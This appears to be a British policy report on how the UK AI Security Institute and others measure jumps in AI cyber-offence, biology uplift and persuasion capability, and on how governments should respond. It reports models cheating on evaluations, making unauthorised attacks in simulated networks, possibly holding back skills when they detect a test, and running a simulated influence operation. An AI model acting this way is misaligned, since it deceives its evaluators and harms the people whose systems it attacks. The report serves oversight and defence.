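If a company released a closed model on 1 January with a new skill at breaking into networks, an open model about as good would, by AISI's estimate, arrive between the start of May and the start of August. If AISI had tested the closed model a month before its release, the government would have five to eight months to prepare. That is enough time to warn the operators of hospitals and power stations, and to use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national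 defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that two pilots with advanced AI had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Five to eight months is not enough time to replace old equipment or pass a law. It is also much shorter than the usual wait between NCSC forecasts, so an open model could catch up with a new closed one before the next forecast.

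The estimate covers only cyber capabilities and could be quite different for biology or persuasion. It also counts from a closed model's release, which may come long after training ends, or never. A government waiting for a public launch of Mythos Preview, for instance, would have started counting too late. Running a very large open model also takes expensive hardware, which will hold back a teenager more than a state or an organised gang.

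If the gap keeps shrinking, checking a closed model before release will give governments less and less time to prepare, so they will have to do more of that work before any model has the skill. That makes scanning more valuable, even with the faults described earlier.

### Sharing the work between countries

Few countries can expect every leading American company to sign an agreement with them, so one option is to work together. In April 2024, Britain and the US agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share access. Later that year, they published results from joint pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

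A wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. It has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mostly work on testing methods. In 2025 they ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. Shared methods are valuable because institutes can make little use of each other's results if they measure different things, but sharing methods does not give members access to models.

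AISI also has its own arrangements with individual countries. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with Australia's new institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together. At the end of November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could help governments that have no testers of their own, if the companies let AISI pass on what it learns.

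Britain's access to models may depend on American goodwill. In October the government said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with leading developers "and the US Government", but did not explain the US role. Nearly all the closed models that AISI most needs come from American companies, and the American centre has explicit instructions to oppose foreign rules that it thinks unnecessary. A British law that forced those companies to hand over their models could therefore cause a quarrel with AISI's closest partner.

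### Whether access should stay voluntary

Speed is the best argument for the present system. An institute and a company can make an agreement without legislation and change it when the technology changes. AISI has changed its name, priorities and ministry in under two years without an Act of Parliament. A law written in 2023 might well have described tests for chatbots, and would then have needed amending once models began to run for hours on their own.

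Companies may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer can show AISI an unfinished model, or a monitoring system that does not work very well, without worrying about a fine. A company would probably not let a regulator attack its internal defences so readily. This openness builds trust over time, and both sides learn things that a formal inspection might miss.

AISI has published findings unflattering to the companies even though it needs their goodwill. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It had already reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. After both reports, AISI went on to test GPT-6 Astra again on Zero Energy.

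Because access is voluntary, a company can refuse it, grant it too late to be useful, or offer a weaker version of the model than the one it plans to sell. Outsiders may never hear about a refusal unless the company or the institute mentions it. The companies that co-operate are also likely to be the ones that worry most about safety, so voluntary access works worst for the developer a government would most want to check.

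Limited publication is another weakness. The American agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, which helps a company fix a flaw but may leave everyone else unaware of it. Liam Byrne, an MP, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, but did not address the redactions. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as a working method of attack, but a company that can make that decision alone may also be tempted to hide what is merely embarrassing.

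On balance, voluntary access has worked well for models from companies that want to be seen co-operating. But a government that relies on it cannot require access if a company stops offering it, and commercial pressure could lead several companies to stop at once.

### Plans to put AISI into law

Britain has been considering a legal basis for some time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described press reports of an earlier plan for an AI bill that would have made companies' existing safety promises legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The move to the Cabinet Office instead brought AISI closer to ministers. The bill has not appeared, and dedicated legislation will now have to wait until after Britain's G20 presidency.

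Ministers have talked more firmly than that timetable suggests. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because its earlier factory laws had achieved little without one. The comparison is a little awkward for him because AISI lacks the legal powers those inspectors had, although it has a large staff and they had too few people.

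For now the government is relying on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October it announced that ministers would consider using the bill and the wider rules around it to deal with AI systems that evade human control, and to have serious incidents and near misses reported. The government's inspection clause would go further, because officials might not need a company's consent. On 30 November, though, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help. One of his four principles for an international agreement is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.

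The US shows no sign of going faster. Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that in September technology executives joined President Trump to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. The European Union is the main exception, because it can legally demand information about models.

A duty on companies to provide their models is different from a guarantee of AISI's independence, though the British debate tends to treat them as one. A duty to provide models would deal with refusal and delay, and the inspection clause may come close to creating one. It would not stop a minister from withholding an inconvenient result, or a future prime minister from closing AISI simply by announcing it. A short law could cover both access and independence by requiring developers of the most capable models to give AISI a full-strength version before release, and by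 letting AISI publish its main findings without permission from the company or the minister. AISI would still not be a regulator, so companies would keep most of their present reasons to talk to it freely. But the law would reach foreign companies only as far as they cared about doing business in Britain.

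## Telling a capability jump from ordinary progress

A new model nearly always scores better than the one before it, so an institute with access to a model has to work out whether the improvement is unusual. To do that, it needs to estimate how good the model would have been if progress had continued at its recent pace. For cyber-offence, AISI bases this estimate on time horizons, which rate a task by how long it would take a human expert.

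### How a time horizon works

AISI starts with a suite of small, self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in something such as a website or program. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

The model then attempts the tasks, and AISI records how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so AISI can estimate the model's horizon, which is how long a task can be before the success rate drops below a chosen level. METR, a research non-profit that applies the same method to software engineering, often uses 50%. AISI focuses on 80%, which gives a shorter horizon but a better idea of what a model can do reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

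Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute figure means that the model succeeds about four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, not that it can work for only 16 minutes. The figure applies only to tasks that resemble those in the suite, and the model may still fail at something a person does in five minutes. AISI also limits how much work the model can put into each task by allowing it only 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

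Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

Here H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. A model whose horizon is well above the curve may represent a jump. AISI warns that the curve is an imperfect model of the past and not a forecast, but a curve of this kind is necessary to say what ordinary progress would have looked like.

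In November 2025 AISI estimated that the doubling time D was 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, which come from different tasks.

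Ordinary progress was already speeding up before the events of April 2026. An official still using the November figure would have expected horizons to grow by a factor of 1.7 in six months, while the February figure implied a factor of 2.4. Some apparent jumps therefore only reflect comparison with an out-of-date trend. But when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring, both were substantially above even the faster February trend.

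### A worked example

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about 6.3 months after it released Sonnet 4.5. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the two trends predict these horizons:

- With D = 8, 16 × 2^(6.3/8) is about 28 minutes.
- With D = 4.7, 16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) is about 40 minutes.

Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI thinks would take an expert at least eight hours, which is 12 times the higher prediction. It solved each one on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

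That comparison exaggerates the jump because it starts from Sonnet 4.5. AISI fits its curve to the most capable models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as "sub-cyber-frontier". The 16 minutes were an example of how to read a result, and the trend line must have been higher at that date.

The conclusion still holds with a much higher starting point. If the best model of September 2025 had an 80% horizon of one hour, the faster trend would predict about two and a half hours by April. Predicting eight hours would require a starting horizon of more than three hours, about 12 times Sonnet 4.5's.

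The example is good evidence that something unusual happened, but it does not establish how unusual it was. Solving six long tasks is not enough to conclude that the 80% horizon is exactly eight hours. The true figure could be far higher, and AISI could not measure it because the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours.

### Attacks on whole networks

Small tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through on its own. In the spring it had two: The Last Ones, the 32-step company network described earlier, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

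Models had been getting further through The Last Ones for some time. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. AISI reported in April that with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview, two months later, averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later finished the same number of times.

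The size of this jump depends on the measure. The best score rose from zero to 30% when measured by completed attacks, and from half to a little over two-thirds when measured by steps completed. The best run by an earlier model had already reached step 22. An all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look sudden, because a model that always fails at the last step scores zero. But only a finished attack is certain to give the attacker control of the network, so it makes sense for AISI to report both measures.

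Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower. The failure was only weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office IT that an attacker has to get through first.

### Why a jump can come without a new release

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3. These results led AISI to warn that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

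Developers can keep training a model without changing its name. Each version had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the improvement there could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least that much almost one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

The dates are also misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls the weaker one an early checkpoint. If so, the apparent month of progress between AISI's two reports was at least partly a delay in getting the stronger version to the testers.

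The same weights can also achieve more with a larger token budget or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. On AISI's ranges, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. An institute that tests each model only on release day will miss such gains. It needs to retest when the weights change, and every few months even if they don't.

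### How measurement misleads

The most common problem in 2026 was that the tests were too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. By May 2026, models working without the token limit had such high success rates on the whole suite that AISI could not calculate time horizons. RAND also found signs of saturation in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

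When a test is saturated, several models usually score near the top, but a test can effectively reach its limit well below 100%. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 old software flaws, a model has to crash a program by using a particular flaw. Epoch AI judged that the instructions did not make this restriction clear enough, so a capable model may lose marks for crashing the program in a different way. About 5% of the descriptions were also too vague to identify the flaw. Scores may therefore stop rising because of faults in the test more than limits in the models.

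Replacement tests do not last long. In June, Epoch AI was still using ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, as a test with plenty of room for higher scores. The test still distinguished between models in July. When the British and American institutes tested the open model Kimi K3, it gained full control of the program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

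A test can also go from too hard to too easy between one model and the next. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed one, so the success rates show only that the range's difficulty lies between the two models' abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Time and cost can still distinguish models with perfect success rates. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

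Token limits tend to hide jumps. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a cap that keeps results comparable over time holds back the newest models most. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is a sign of this, as on both of AISI's older ranges at 100 million tokens. Raising the cap only for new models would exaggerate the jump, because part of it would come from the extra budget. The best solution is to run every model at the old limit for comparison, then run the new ones again at a much higher limit to see what they can do.

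Estimates of model capability are unreliable for the longest tasks because there are so few to test on. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long they take people. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks of that length would have about a one in four chance (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26) of solving six chosen at random, so a perfect score on six doesn't establish that a model can solve nearly all of them.

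Very wide error bars are the usual symptom. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The choice of statistical model also starts to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated some recent models' horizons but had less effect on older ones. Correcting it cut the recent figures by up to 20%. That is small compared with the gap in April, but it could account for an apparent break in a trend when the gap is smaller.

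Undefended targets cause a different error. The older ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the NCSC noted in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and easy to detect. All models get the same easy target, so a large difference between two models can still be real, but you can't predict much from either score about how a model would do against a well-guarded bank.

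Zero Energy was more realistic because it had automated protection. Still, AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger security features for technical reasons, and Zorz notes that, unlike most organisations' networks, this one had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show a model's upper limit. The next version will have one starting point outside the network and another inside, so that testers can distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards.

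Models can also cheat, for example by finding an answer that the testers left within reach, which usually inflates their scores. Cheating shows up in the logs as a success that skips steps the task should require, so someone has to read the logs before announcing a jump. Models can benefit from a shortcut without cheating, too, as when the faulty router on Zero Energy let them reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones.

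Capability jumps are harder to spot in models that can detect a test. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to enter outside systems without permission, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. Prophet Security's *What OpenAI Astra Means for Security Operations* reports that Yonadav Shavit, a former OpenAI researcher, cautioned that a model may behave well because it detects an evaluation. He was talking about behaviour, but a model could also hide a capability jump by holding back its skills during a test. Testers can look for this by disguising some tasks as ordinary work and comparing the scores with those from undisguised tests.

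When testing is interrupted and measurements are months apart, several small gains can look like one large one. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident it reported in August and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Was Mythos Preview overrated?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and had been released without catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

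Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked equal. Some comparisons used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests that were nearly saturated. Newer tests that were further from saturation showed a clear gap.

Seven months is a large lead, but the worked example implies a larger one. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon 12 times the predicted one would put Mythos Preview about 17 months ahead of the trend. The two measures use different scales, so they need not agree, but the difference is another reason to think Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes was too low a starting point.

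More usefully, Epoch AI separated exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack) from vulnerability discovery (finding the flaw). It found a clear jump in exploit development, but the evidence on vulnerability discovery was mixed. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

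But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was noticeably better than the earlier tools. One project cannot establish whether the model is better, and new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, but it is a fairer test of the model than a count of flaws that rises with spending.

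AISI was more cautious than Epoch AI about the trend, but it described the two models' gains more emphatically. In May it said it could not tell whether the models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. In July it described their gains as among the largest it had seen since it began testing. It also placed GPT-5.5 well above the trend, whereas Epoch AI placed that model much closer to it. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, because AISI's small tasks were by then too easy to show how far apart the models were.

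The agreement between AISI and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's hacking tasks and ranges, and the ranges account for some of Mythos Preview's lead. METR's software tests offer a separate check and show a weaker effect. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. However, METR had tested only the early checkpoint, and software engineering is a broader skill than hacking.

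On this evidence, Mythos Preview was a jump in exploiting flaws and in running long attacks without help, but it has not been shown to be a jump in finding flaws. As a result, defenders who had already used older models to search their code had less to fear from the new one than those who had not, but everyone had less time to install fixes.

Results from later models make a one-off jump look unlikely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found. After the Zero Energy tests, AISI said that it had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and saw no sign of a slowdown. It still cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can yet plot the autumn's models on the same curve as the spring's. METR has a similar difficulty with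 the skills used in AI research, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as getting harder to measure.

### When to raise the alarm

An institute that waits until it is sure will usually be late, so it needs a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Let p be the probability that a jump is real, C the cost of responding to an alarm, and B the harm that the response would prevent if the jump is real. A false alarm wastes C. A miss loses B − C, the harm that a warning would have prevented less the cost of preventing it. Raising the alarm is the better choice when p × (B − C) is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

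p > C / B

As with scanners' warnings, the threshold for acting depends on the response. Suppose a confidential warning to one agency costs £50,000 in staff time and would prevent £5 million of damage if the jump is real. The institute should send it if the chance of a real jump is above 1%. If an emergency campaign to update the country's computers would cost £200 million and prevent £500 million of damage, the threshold is 40%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but the thresholds are so far apart that using the same one for both responses makes little sense.

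Test results then change p, the probability of a real jump. If one new model in ten is a real jump, and a test flags 90% of the real jumps and 20% of the other models, a flag raises p from 10% to 33%. That is more than enough for the confidential warning but too low for the campaign. A flag from a second, independent test of the same quality raises p to 69%, which is enough for both. A second test that reuses the first one's data adds much less.

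A workable rule has two stages. The institute should tell the responsible agency privately, within days, if a model scores above the range predicted by the recent trend, completes a kind of task no model has completed before, or reaches the top of a test. A test that models have maxed out cannot rule out a jump, but officials may be reassured by its flat line of perfect scores. The institute should then retest with the latest checkpoint, a larger budget and a harder task, and recommend expensive or public action only if a separate set of tests confirms the result.

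Mythos Preview would have triggered the private warning in April, on its first completed run of The Last Ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have triggered it in November. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra from 10 to 13 November but published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A warning based on the published result would have come too late for anyone to act before release.

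Attack statistics are a poor way to judge whether an alarm was justified. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the expected rise in cyberattacks had not appeared by September, so a critic could have called the spring's warnings false. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Even that rise did not clearly vindicate the warnings, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. An institute can learn more about its own judgement by retesting the model six months after each alarm, using better tests, to check whether it really had the skill.

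## Checking test scores against real laboratory work and persuasion

A model's test score can rise sharply without much change in what people can do with the model. An agency responsible for dangerous pathogens needs to know whether the model would let someone do harm that they could not do with a search engine, and a score on exam questions does not measure that. The problem is smaller for cyber-offence, because a model can carry out a whole attack itself. In a laboratory, a person still has to handle the cells, and a persuasive message works only if it changes the reader's mind.

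Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

### How an uplift study works

The researchers recruit people like those they are worried about, such as beginners with no laboratory training, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group can use the model, while the control group gets the same time, equipment and internet access but no model. Both groups attempt the same real task, and an assessor who does not know which group anyone was in checks the results against a standard set in advance.

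Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the model, and their success would make it look more useful than it is. The control group shows how many people would have succeeded anyway. With a model's help, 69% of beginners could grow human cells in a laboratory, but 55% managed it without, so the result is less alarming than the first figure alone suggests.

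Some studies report uplift as a ratio of odds, which makes it sound bigger than a ratio of success rates would. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean that 54% of the model group did, a rate 2.7 times as high. This is still a large effect, but participants only had to write the instructions, not follow them.

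### High scores on laboratory questions

AISI also tests models on their own. In one set of tests, a model writes a laboratory protocol and other models grade it out of 10. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. AISI checked some of the grades by trying the protocols in a real laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

Another set of questions is about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model that AISI tested could beat them. The best model scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher than the experts' score. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish.

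An official might conclude from these scores that a beginner now gets better help from a chatbot than from a nearby expert. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gave no figures for these studies, and persistence could explain the link between use and success, since persistent people would probably both ask more questions and do better in the laboratory.

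### What happened in the laboratory

The best public check on these scores comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates. All of them had four hours of training in using a model before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

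The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They got goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

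The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five people without them (6.6%).

That result leaves open whether the models were useful. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

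The other results slightly favour the models. The model group did better at four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 69% and 55%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group was also further along at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

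Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The top of the range is still useful to an agency because it makes a tenfold increase in the number of capable amateurs very unlikely with the models of mid-2025, though the number could have more than doubled.

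### Why good answers did not produce good results

Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with access to models asked for their first materials sooner than people without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. AISI had noticed a similar weakness. The models it tested could find pieces of DNA in online databases but had trouble putting them together in the right order.

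Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although models had just become better than experts at interpreting them. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, which differs from what AISI reported from its own studies.

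Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* found a much larger effect in a study without any physical work. Beginners worked at a computer on problems in virology and DNA design, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with a model were about four times as accurate as those without. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that beginners with a model could largely work out what to do but still had trouble doing it.

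The trial's conditions were easier than a criminal's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a criminal would have to find or build, and split the work into separate tasks. But participants could work only four hours a day, with no homework and no help from other people.

Its biggest limitation now is the age of the models. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and others of that generation. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues for repeating such studies regularly. That would be expensive, because each needs a staffed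 laboratory and months of people's time. Most earlier laboratory studies were short or very small. In the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, volunteers attempted a single procedure with either OpenAI's o1 or the internet alone.

### Common methods, and other routes to the same skill

Researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is enough to matter. An evaluator can produce a reassuring result by choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish, or an alarming one by giving the control group poor resources. CAISSI has begun work on shared methods. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments by 22 February on a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence.

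Trials of beginners with chatbots may miss a danger involving the specialised AI tools that biologists use, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biosecurity researchers used to treat chatbots and these tools as separate problems, because chatbots help beginners reach a basic level and the tools help experts go further. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that AI agents that write software blur this distinction, because they could help someone modify or build a specialised tool. Luca Righetti was also a senior author on the laboratory trial.

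In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether leading coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. Giving sensitive tools only to approved users protects much less if an agent can rebuild them from a scientific paper. An agency that monitored only what beginners achieve with chatbots would miss this risk.

### What makes a model persuasive

Persuasion is easier to test on people because the task is a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, from AISI and several universities, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. People in the main groups then chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them,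 and rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average chat lasted nine minutes.

The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all conditions. The average was 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5 for the larger GPT-4.5, and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

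The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of a dozen draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
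| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Personal targeting, which many people fear most, made the least difference. GPT-4o, like Mythos Preview, changed considerably under the same name. Its two versions, released less than eight months apart, differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An institute that mainly tested the biggest new models could easily miss such a change.

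To pick the best draft, the researchers trained a second model to predict which possible reply would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that size can run on a laptop, so testing the model as released would understate what a determined group could do with it.

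The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers compared with professional human checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a large open model to make things up reduced its accuracy without increasing its persuasiveness. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong.

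Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Outside the survey

The researchers paid the participants, although most chatted for much longer than the fee required. An ordinary voter may never start a long political conversation with a chatbot. The experiments also left out rival campaigns and did not test whether the effect builds up or wears off when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for months. They did not measure votes either, and someone may move 10 points on a question about rail fares and still vote for the same party.

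A campaign's effect depends as much on how many people it reaches as on how persuasive its model is. Suppose 2% of voters have one such conversation, it moves each of them 10 points, and 40% of the shift lasts until polling day. Average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.08 points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. If the campaign reached 30% of voters, the shift would be 1.2 points, enough to matter in a close contest if it carried over into votes.

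In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which AISI estimated was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In related experiments, using a chatbot had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge as searching the internet. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the experiments tested what people learned, and a campaign would be more interested in what it could persuade them to believe.

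Hackenburg and colleagues had only suggested that models might beat the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported that they do, at least in writing. The result may not apply to face-to-face canvassing, because in text a model has the advantage of being able to produce a page of evidence in seconds. Other researchers have since found that AI can persuade people to take political actions, which is closer to a campaign's goal than changing their survey answers.

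Developers have also started to test whether a model can organise an influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which the model plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. A version with reduced safety training did better than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Because the operation was simulated, the scores don't measure how many real people such a campaign would convince.

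### What can be confirmed in days

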